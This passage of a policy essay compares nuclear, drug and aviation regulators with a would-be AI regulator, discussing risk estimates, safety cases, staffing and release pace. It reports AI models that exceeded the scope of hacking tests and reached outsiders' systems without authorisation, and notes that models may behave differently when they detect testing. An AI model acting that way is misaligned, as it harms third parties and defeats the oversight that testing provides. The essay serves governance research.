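The accident changed how the commission worked. According to the NRC, it now keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, requires plants to report serious events immediately, and staffs an operations centre around the clock. The resident inspector programme had already begun in 1977, and the accident led the NRC to expand it. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter safety and training standards between 1979 and 1985, but also some loosening, through efforts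 to streamline licensing.

The Three Mile Island (TMI) accident changed staffing less. The NRC told Congress in 1979 that its budget needs were "predominantly influenced by TMI", and Congress had by then provided 146 positions to deal with the accident. The commission already employed well over 2,000 people, so those positions increased its staff by at most about 7%. Even if later budgets had tripled that number, the accident would account for only about 15% of the 2,900 staff in the 2025 budget request.

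### Powers that did not need a disaster

Reactor licensing began without an accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a federal licence to build or run a commercial reactor, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened three years later. The government had held a monopoly on reactors and their fuel since 1946, so the 1954 law let private companies into the industry rather than restricting a freedom they already had. Hiroshima had also shown that nuclear technology was dangerous, though engineers could not yet say how likely a reactor accident was. Private companies already own frontier AI, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they now have, which is politically harder.

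Genetic engineering is a better precedent for AI in this respect. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments. Scientists discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The technique had still caused no known harm in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited the most worrying experiments and set levels of physical containment for others.

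The guidelines worked because most of the scientists depended on NIH money and could lose it. Companies that paid for their own research followed them voluntarily. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. That is reasonable for university research, but frontier AI companies raise their own money, so no public funder can pressure them in the same way. The guidelines show that rules can precede harm, but they didn't lead to a large agency.

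The FDA, by contrast, grew large, partly because of demand for faster drug approvals. Edgar and Rothman describe how the AIDS epidemic turned patients against the caution that thalidomide had encouraged, because people who were dying wanted access to any drug that might help. Drug companies had complained about delays for years. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The staff reviewing new drugs grew by about three-quarters in eight years, and the typical approval time roughly halved.

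The part of the FDA's growth that industry paid for fits capture theory better than the tragedy narrative, since companies got faster decisions in return. Those faster decisions may have reduced safety. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter traced flaws in drug review to legislation meant to balance safety with prompt approval. The FDA is also a difficult benchmark for agency size because some of its reviewers are there to make decisions quickly. Fewer people could do the same reviews if companies were willing to wait longer.

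### The case against acting early

A government that acts before a disaster can also act before it understands the technology. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026) retells the history of the standard cautionary example, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the Red Flag Acts. The act required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. It set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but it also applied to the one-ton motor cars that appeared in the 1880s. Their speed limit did not rise to fourteen miles an hour until 1896.

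The Act is weaker evidence against early regulation than it looks. Speakers in the 1865 debate mentioned fatal accidents, so Parliament was not acting before any harm had occurred. Carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, had also lobbied for restrictions. Lindsey does not try to prove the common claim that the Act cost Britain its lead in car-making. The Act burdened steam vehicles for three decades, but it could have held back British petrol cars for only about ten years, because Karl Benz did not patent his car until 1886.

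Parliament's clearest mistake was leaving the rules in place after the vehicles had changed. The NIH, by contrast, began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, as the experiments came to look safer. An early rule does less damage if someone has to review it by a fixed date.

American steamboat law went wrong in another way. Congress passed its first safety act in July 1838, less than three months after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. The act required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler. District judges, who appointed the inspectors, struggled to find people who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked while carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Lindsey infers that an inspector had approved the boat, because its officers were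 acquitted.

Congress passed a stricter law 33 days after that wreck. It set detailed standards for boilers and required licences for pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded with more than 2,400 people aboard. Over 1,700 of them probably died. Congress took another six years to create a national inspection service.

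None of these laws came early, since Robert Fulton's *Clermont* had steamed up the Hudson in 1807. The problem in 1838 was that Congress acted before the government employed people who knew what made a boiler safe. This is a reason to build up AI testing bodies before an accident, even for someone who thinks it is too early to regulate AI. If legislators write a law in 33 days, they will need advice from people who have already spent years testing models.

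### Too strict, too weak, and under new orders

In 2026 Blake Scholl, who founded the supersonic aircraft company Boom, responded to Khanna's call for an AI agency like the NRC by arguing that the NRC stifled nuclear power. President Trump had made a similar charge in an executive order in May 2025. According to the order, utilities completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

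The timing only partly supports this charge. Orders for new reactors had all but stopped before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed five decades of American nuclear construction costs in 2020 and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They attributed only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety regulation. But some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy the NRC's rules. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much, and it was not the only cause.

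There is better evidence that the NRC's headcount has not tracked its workload. Power Magazine's *Lawmakers Press for Smaller, More Efficient NRC* reports figures that Representative Bill Flores presented at a congressional hearing. Between 2005 and the projections for 2016, the agency's activity fell by about 38% while its headcount rose by 21%. On those figures, staff per unit of activity almost doubled. Flores wanted a smaller agency, and the activity figure depends on how one weights different kinds of work, but staff per unit of activity would still have risen if activity had fallen much less.

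The NRC hired the extra staff for an expected revival of nuclear power, which then produced very few reactors. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount* (Testa 2009) describes the hiring. The agency later proposed cutting its staff from 3,396 to 3,247, partly because two reactors in South Carolina had been cancelled, RadWaste Monitor reported. Its request for 2025 was lower still, at about 2,900. A benchmark based on the 3,396 figure would call for 17% more staff than one based on the 2025 request, although the number of reactors had hardly changed.

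The FDA has faced the same complaint of excessive caution. Critics cited by Edgar and Rothman calculated that approval of a new drug took a couple of years and cost a few million dollars in 1960, but took an average of ten years and cost nearly $100 million in the 1970s. Others strongly disputed that regulation had caused a "drug lag". Edgar and Rothman give a plausible reason why officials might be too cautious, which is that Kelsey became a heroine for refusing an approval, while officials got no such recognition for approving good drugs.

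The FAA's recent history suggests the opposite. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did such work for the agency. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had.

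The FAA, with 45,000 employees, therefore had about as many people overseeing Boeing's certification work as the European AI Office has in its safety unit. The agency was not too small overall, but it probably had too few people in that role and was too willing to rely on Boeing. An accident again led to a new law when Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

The NRC is changing even as people hold it up as a model. In February 2025 President Trump brought independent agencies' rules under White House review. His May 2025 order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor. It also called for staff cuts, though it allowed teams that license new reactors to grow, and told the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners.

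The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that these changes subordinate nuclear safety to political aims. It objects that the two departments have an incentive to speed up the adoption of AI and lack relevant experience with radiation limits. The institute campaigns for tighter regulation. A supporter of the orders could answer that an elected president is entitled to decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Either way, anyone who recommends "an agency like the NRC" now has to specify whether they mean the NRC before or after these changes.

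### What the history changes

This history supports about half of the sceptic's argument against using mature regulators to measure a shortfall. Their headcounts do not show what their work requires, but fear after accidents is not the main reason. The FAA's headcount depends mostly on air traffic, the FDA's partly on how quickly companies want decisions, and the NRC's partly on reactors that were never built. An AI testing body has no counterpart to any of these. This does not change the task-based estimate of testing staff, which is in the low hundreds.

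The comparison of legal powers is stronger. In 1937 the FDA had enough staff to recover a poison from 15 states but almost no legal authority to do so. If AISI found a model dangerous and the developer wanted to release it anyway, AISI would have similarly little legal power to stop the release, and doubling its staff would not change that.

Accidents are useful to someone designing an AI regulator because they show which failure a rule was meant to fix. The designer can then ask whether the same failure could happen with AI. Immediate reporting of serious events clearly applies, since an AI company can also notice a problem before the government does. Delegated certification needs more care after the 737 MAX crashes, because an AI regulator, like the FAA, would be tempted to rely on company staff because they know the product best.

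The role of accidents weakens the comparison most when it is used for prediction. If new powers depend partly on accidents, forecasting when AI bodies will get them means forecasting when an accident will happen, and the history of other industries can't supply that date. That history is a better guide to what would happen after an accident. Kefauver already had a bill and Curtis a plan, and both got much of what they wanted, though Kefauver lost the price controls. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a libertarian review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, emphasises that officials also exploited such openings to expand their influence. After a serious AI accident, Congress would probably start from proposals already in circulation, which now include Sunstein's commission, Liccardo's referee and the House bill to give CAISI a basis in law.

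## Does the comparison survive AI's general-purpose reach and uncertain harms?

Every agency in that history oversaw a product with a known purpose. A reactor makes electricity at one site, an aircraft type carries people and freight, and a company seeking approval for a drug tells the FDA which disease it treats. A frontier model has no comparable stated use. The same model drafts contracts, writes software, answers medical questions and helps chemists, and its developer can't list in advance everything customers will do with it.

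AI also differs in how little anyone knows about its harm pathways, the chains of events by which a technology leads to injury or loss. Nobody can estimate how often the disasters that people fear from AI will happen, or explain why they would, as engineers can for an overheating reactor core. This gap weakens the comparison more than the breadth of AI's uses does.

### One model, many uses

A model used for many purposes could need more oversight, because each hazard requires its own tests and specialists. A biologist who can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may be little help in judging whether it could break into a power company's network.

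Covering more hazards would add fewer staff than one might expect. Each major test accounts for about 25 of the roughly 130 auditors in the task-based estimate, so one more hazard of the same size would add about 25. Four more would bring the total to about 230.

A government can also limit an AI regulator to catastrophic risks, leaving medical uses with the FDA and lending decisions with bank supervisors. Dropping the two major tests of how people use a model and how it affects society would cut the total to about 80.

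European law already makes a similar division. As *Catastrophic Liability* explains, the EU's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk" because of what people use them for, such as hiring or policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on what a model can do. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A program that ranks job applicants falls under the high-risk rules, and the model it runs on may also fall under the systemic-risk rules.

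Electricity is a general-purpose technology too, and governments divide its oversight in much the same way. One set of officials supervises power stations and another sets safety standards for appliances, so nobody expects power station operators to foresee every use of an appliance.

If oversight of AI is divided among sector regulators, a fault in one model could appear in hospitals, banks and law firms in the same week while each regulator sees only the cases in its own sector. This is a good reason to have someone collect incident reports from every sector, but a weaker reason to hire many more people to test models.

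Medicines are also used for more than their approved purposes. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about one in five prescriptions from office-based doctors were off-label. The FDA still manages to regulate drugs. But a doctor normally decides whether a patient should get a drug, while people usually use AI models without an intermediary.

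AI's wide reach changes the estimated staff shortfall by dozens of people in either direction. It is a bigger problem for rule design, because a risk limit has to be set per unit of exposure, such as flight-hours in aviation or years of operation in nuclear power. For a model that millions of people use for different things, a regulator could count conversations, users or months on the market, and the same model might pass on one count and fail on another.

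### How the older agencies put numbers on danger

Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the number of times per year that a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat and suffer serious damage. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Britain's regulator limits the risk of death instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the regulator considers a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if that risk is below one in a million.

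Engineers get such numbers largely from fault trees. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one of several failures would be enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

Suppose a reactor loses grid power and needs a diesel generator to run its cooling pumps. It has two generators, and either one is enough. The figures here are invented but realistic in size.

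| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The grid fails | 0.05 per year |
| The first generator fails to start | 0.02 |
| The second generator fails to start | 0.02 |
| A flood or contaminated fuel disables both generators | 0.001 |
| Operators fail to restore power before the fuel overheats | 0.2 |

The chance that both generators fail independently is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Adding the chance of a shared cause gives 0.0014. The frequency of core damage by this route is then 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.2, or 0.000014 per year, which is about once in 71,000 years. This is roughly a seventh of the NRC's benchmark.

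An engineer who forgot about floods would get an estimate of once in 250,000 years, which is too optimistic by a factor of 3.5. This is roughly what went wrong at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) points out that the plant's designers had settled the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators before construction began. The method's accuracy depends on the list of failures that goes into it, but most of the numbers on the list can come from records. For example, grid operators log their failures, and plants regularly test their generators.

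In American aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident from such faults per ten million flight-hours. They divided this limit among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures, which gave one in a billion for each. The calculation can still go wrong when it depends on how people will respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software within a few seconds, but the crews in both crashes could not.

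The FDA relies on controlled trials because the human body is too complicated to model with a fault tree. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment and count what happens to each group. They often don't know exactly how the drug works, which shows that a mature regulator can cope with uncertainty about how a harm occurs if it can measure outcomes. But trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

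### The inputs that are missing for AI

A fault tree for misuse is easy to draw. Suppose the accident is an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and succeeds only because a model helped the attacker. Someone has to attempt such an attack, get past the model's safeguards, and receive help that turns a failure into a success. The ranges below are illustrative guesses.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | Possible evidence |
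| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 100 | Intelligence reports, developers' logs |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 50% | Testers who try to defeat them |
| Share of those that succeed because of the model | 0.1% | 5% | Trials of people with and without the model |

Multiplying the low guesses gives one attack in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high guesses gives five attacks every two years. No such attack is publicly known, which makes the top of the range implausible but is little evidence about the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a target under which a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths would be unacceptable, and even the product of the low guesses is a hundred times higher than that.

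Developers have begun to collect some of the evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. However, a company knows only about the attempts it detects, and its logs don't cover attackers who prepare without its model.

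Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, according to a blog post on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear plant would log an emergency generator as out of service, and the engineer would include the lost months in the fault tree, but an AI company can only account for a gap in this way if it knows that the safeguard is off.

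The other tree concerns a model that acts against its developer's intent. It needs to include how often the model tries something harmful, how often monitoring misses the attempt, and how often a missed attempt does serious damage. Some real counts exist for this tree, but the rates calculated from them depend heavily on the choice of denominator.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Britain's AISI, which ran the test, had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

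Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different group of cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It then found a fourth, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and found no others as serious, which works out to four in 481 million, or one in 120 million.

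These rates run from one in five to one in 120 million, and none of them measures how often the model fails for an ordinary customer. The highest comes from a task that invited hacking, while the lowest includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model probably had no chance to do anything similar. All four incidents in the wider search arose in evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although it was told it had no access. They should not be counted as four independent failures, just as the loss of two generators to the same flood should not be counted as two.

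People also disagree about what failed. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about Anthropic Mowshowitz summarises, objected that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and had later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. An engineer would need to settle what failed before using the data, because fixing a network setting won't make a model less willing to break into computers.

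### What a safety case can establish today

A developer without reliable probabilities can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when regulators came to doubt that following design rules was enough. The developer has to persuade a reviewer who starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

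Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, since a convincing document is easier to write than a sound one. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. They also describe the methods for frontier AI as early-stage. For current models, they sketch an "inability argument" that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They say nobody yet knows how to provide reliable assurance for much more capable models.

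Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts so far to assess AI risk. It breaks the danger from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) into separate claims, much as a fault tree would, but gives their likelihoods in words instead of numbers. It calls strong hidden capabilities "unlikely" and severe, undetected misalignment across many situations "very unlikely". Readers can follow the argument, but they can't multiply these likelihoods to get an overall probability, and they may disagree about whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.1%.

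METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of these claims in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low.

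They agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities gets weaker each time the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

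A testing body can therefore establish a lot about what a model can do, and something about how it behaves in a test. That is enough to support rules that tighten when a model passes a capability threshold, an approach Koessler and colleagues recommend. They would use risk estimates to help set the thresholds but would not let an estimate settle a decision alone, partly because a strict numerical limit would reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. A rule copied from the FAA's one-in-a-billion standard would have this problem, since no outsider could show that the company's number was wrong.

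### Nuclear power also began with guesses

Defenders of the comparison can reply that uncertainty of this kind was once normal in nuclear power. In March 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear power station had opened, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory completed WASH-740, a study of major reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated reactors, wanted the study because Congress was considering how to insure the new industry. The study's worst case for a reactor about 30 miles from a large city was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

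The scientists could calculate how a radioactive cloud would spread but not how often one would escape, so they asked experts. Some refused to answer because, they said, a number would be meaningless for something so uncertain. The others put the chance of an accident with major effects on the public at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The highest guess was 10,000 times the lowest, fairly close to the spread in the misuse table.

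The government went ahead anyway. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million private insurers would offer and capped the industry's liability at the total. To get a reactor licensed, an applicant described to the AEC the "maximum credible accident", the worst that engineers considered realistic, and showed that the containment building and the distance from towns would protect the public. The AEC did not ask for the probability of an accident.

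The first systematic estimate came in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people who spent three years on WASH-1400, a study of two American reactors. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch forwards wherever a safety system might work or fail. Reactors had been operating for only a few years, so the team also used failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts from other industries. They concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

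In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method behind the estimate but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Yet the study had also found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with minor faults, a valve that stuck open and operators who misread what was happening. After that, regulators took the method more seriously. In 1988 the NRC asked the companies running nuclear plants to search every plant for weak points, and they mostly used Rasmussen's method.

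A government can license a technology whose risks it can't quantify, as the United States did for 18 years. This history doesn't show that the results were good. Officials planned for the worst credible accident and neglected more ordinary ones, and an AI regulator that tests mainly for help with bioweapons could make the same mistake.

### Could AI's risks become measurable?

AI has an advantage over nuclear power in that a testing body can run a model through the same scenario as many times as its budget allows, while nobody can cause a thousand reactor accidents to measure how often the emergency cooling works. Three million runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that scenario is below one in a million. A developer can also search hundreds of millions of records after an incident, as Anthropic did.

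However, the result holds only for that model in that scenario. Rasmussen's team could borrow data from other industries because a valve behaves much the same in a reactor as in a chemical works, and its behavior changes little from year to year. A new model isn't an assembly of old parts with known failure rates. The example safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows for this with an expiry condition. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for a limited amount of further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

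Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the chance that capabilities or tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. Nuclear engineers never had to allow for this problem, because a valve cannot detect a test.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Lewis's group could criticize WASH-1400 in detail because the government had published it with its technical appendices. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But when an AEC update of WASH-740 produced much worse casualty figures in the mid-1960s, the agency kept it from the public until 1973.

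Verma and Williams attribute the safety of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, training and models of how equipment fails. They think that work on safety cases for frontier AI leaves questions unanswered. A forecast that AI will get its own WASH-1400 after 18 years therefore has little support, since the nuclear timetable depended on stable designs and reusable parts, which AI lacks.

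Misuse is harder still, because attackers look for whatever the safeguards miss. But the nuclear industry has never solved this problem by calculation. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, and the NRC doesn't ask plants to estimate how likely an attack is. Instead, it specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills, and requires each plant to be able to defeat them. Its inspectors test this with mock attacks.

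Core damage frequency is therefore the wrong part of nuclear regulation to compare with the risk of AI misuse, but an AI regulator could copy the security rules. It might describe an attacker, such as a chemistry graduate with six months to spare and several stolen accounts, and require developers to show that their safeguards would stop that person. Officials would have to update the description as attackers learned, but they wouldn't need to know how many such people exist.

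### Pathogens and chemicals, or reactors?

Some researchers think reactors and aircraft are the wrong comparison. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from Apollo Research, instead draws its comparisons from pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, partly because accidents with them can unfold quickly and be hard to remedy. In these fields, American officials already control what a company or laboratory does with a product before it goes on sale.

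AI models closely resemble pathogens in one important respect, because a thief can make more of either. The thief can grow more of a pathogen from a stolen sample, or copy a model's stolen weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for almost nothing. Reactors and aircraft cannot be multiplied this way. Once copies are circulating, no authority can recall them all.

While the weights stay on the developer's servers, though, the company can switch a model off for everyone, which no one can do with a virus or a persistent chemical. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong for stolen or openly published weights and weaker for a model available only through the company. It also understates how far the harm from a reactor can spread. Chernobyl contaminated land across Europe, and the area around the plant is still closed after 40 years, although a small test reactor could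 not cause harm on that scale.

Chemicals offer a different lesson, which is that a regulator should expect some harms to get through testing and should keep the power to act later. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use as refrigerants around 1930 and spread to spray cans, foams and solvents because they were cheap, stable and neither poisonous nor flammable. They would have passed any test of the 1930s, and nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Frontier models likewise have many uses and could cause harm in ways that are not yet known.

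*Catastrophic Liability*, which prefers the nuclear parallel, compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of such a catastrophe can seem unclear for AI. Its point about misuse is more useful. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by a third party if the operator's security was inadequate, and the paper would hold AI companies responsible in the same way. Pathogen rules require a laboratory to guard its samples, but the nuclear precedent also establishes who pays for the harm if someone breaches security.

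A regulator can borrow from several of these industries. When it writes rules, how closely an industry resembles AI matters less than whether the rule depends on an estimate that nobody has. The pathogen rules, for example, don't require an estimate of how likely an outbreak is. Before a laboratory may hold certain organisms, it must register with the health department, submit plans for security, safe handling and emergencies, and accept a security check by the Attorney General. The rules do rely on an official list of organisms known to be dangerous. A new model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it, so an AI version would need a different trigger, such as the EU's computing threshold.

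The chemical rules pass as well. The EPA, which ranked first in the scoring of federal agencies, lets a company try out a new chemical on a limited market if it shows that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and states the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed. An AI company could release a model to a fixed number of users on similar terms. Even the liability cap of 1957 would qualify, since Congress set it when the experts' guesses differed by a factor of 10,000. But an AI regulator can't yet borrow the part of nuclear and aviation practice that people tend to admire most, a numerical limit on the chance of disaster and a credible way to show that a design meets it.

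## What changes when a handful of companies release new models every few months?

An AI regulator that borrowed nuclear security rules would apply them to very few companies. In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten. By contrast, the NRC oversees 94 reactors at 54 sites, and the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, in an industry with hundreds of companies. Aviation is more similar, since Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, though the FAA also certifies business jets, helicopters and engines.

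These numbers matter most when someone uses a mature regulator's headcount to estimate how understaffed AI oversight is. Staff per company is a fairer comparison than total headcount, because much of an agency's work grows with the number of companies and sites it oversees. The total from an industry with dozens or hundreds of them will exaggerate what AI needs.

### Staff per company

Britain's AISI has about 100 technical staff, or about 33 per company if there are three companies and 17 if there are six. The European AI Office's safety unit has 40 people, or between 7 and 13 per company for the same range.

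Banking offers a well-documented benchmark for staffing. Bennett writes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) report slightly different numbers, based on time records from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional branch that supervises most of those groups. Its teams for the largest financial companies had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in subjects such as credit risk added another nine per company on average, for a total of about 21.

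By this measure, AISI already has about as many people per company as the New York Fed. But the two groups do different jobs. AISI's staff test models and do research, and a company can refuse them access, whereas a New York Fed team has the legal authority to demand any report the company produces.

The New York Fed's teams are also only part of bank supervision. The Federal Reserve had about 4,500 supervisory staff in 2015, according to the economists Lucca and Townsend, and several other agencies oversee parts of the same banking groups. In May 2012 the New York Times counted roughly 110 federal examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, and they still failed to stop the trades that cost the bank more than $6 billion that year. However, JPMorgan employed about 260,000 people, far more than the leading AI developers, which employ thousands.

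Simple division also understates the expertise each company faces, because the same biologist can test one company's model this month and another's the next, provided their launches don't coincide. The calculation leaves out foreign developers and companies that publish their models' weights. British or American officials can download and test an open-weight model from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, which adds to their work, but they can't question the company's staff.

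If AI companies needed supervisory teams as large as the New York Fed's, three to six companies would need about 60 to 130 supervisors, and ten would need about 210. Some of these supervisors would do the same work as the roughly 130 auditors in the task-based estimate. Even if none did, six companies would need only about 260 people in total.

### Reviews that would outlast the model

The speed of releases is a bigger difficulty than the number of companies. The table compares the length of some American regulatory reviews with the time between major model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026.

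| Case | Dates or target | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia | March 2008 to February 2012 | nearly 4 years |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | January 2012 to March 2017 | just over 5 years |
| New drug, standard review | FDA target | 12 months |
| New drug, priority review | FDA target | 8 months |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | 5 February to 5 March 2026 | 4 weeks |
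| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 5 March to 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview | 5 February to 7 April 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 April to 16 April 2026 | 9 days |

The upper rows measure how long a review took, and the lower rows how soon another model followed. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so its last two entries are not quite comparable with the others. Still, a model that went through the FDA's standard review would probably be several versions old by the time the FDA decided. The FDA handles more new drugs a year than there are frontier models, so the obstacle is the delay rather than the number of products. A drug works just as well after a year's wait, but a model would have to compete with much better ones by then. AI companies would therefore fight a long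 review harder than drug companies do.

The older agencies don't repeat the full review for every change. The FDA, for example, sorts changes to how a company makes an approved drug. Major changes need approval in advance, moderate ones need notice, and minor ones go in an annual report. An AI regulator could sort model updates similarly, but companies would have a reason to make big changes look small. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a variant of a design from 1967, and Boeing wanted to keep it similar enough that airlines wouldn't have to give pilots expensive simulator training. That gave Boeing a motive to play down the new flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes.

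The pace may also be rising. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this more broadly as developing AI systems twice as quickly. However, the estimate is based mainly on benchmark scores and doesn't mean twice as many releases.

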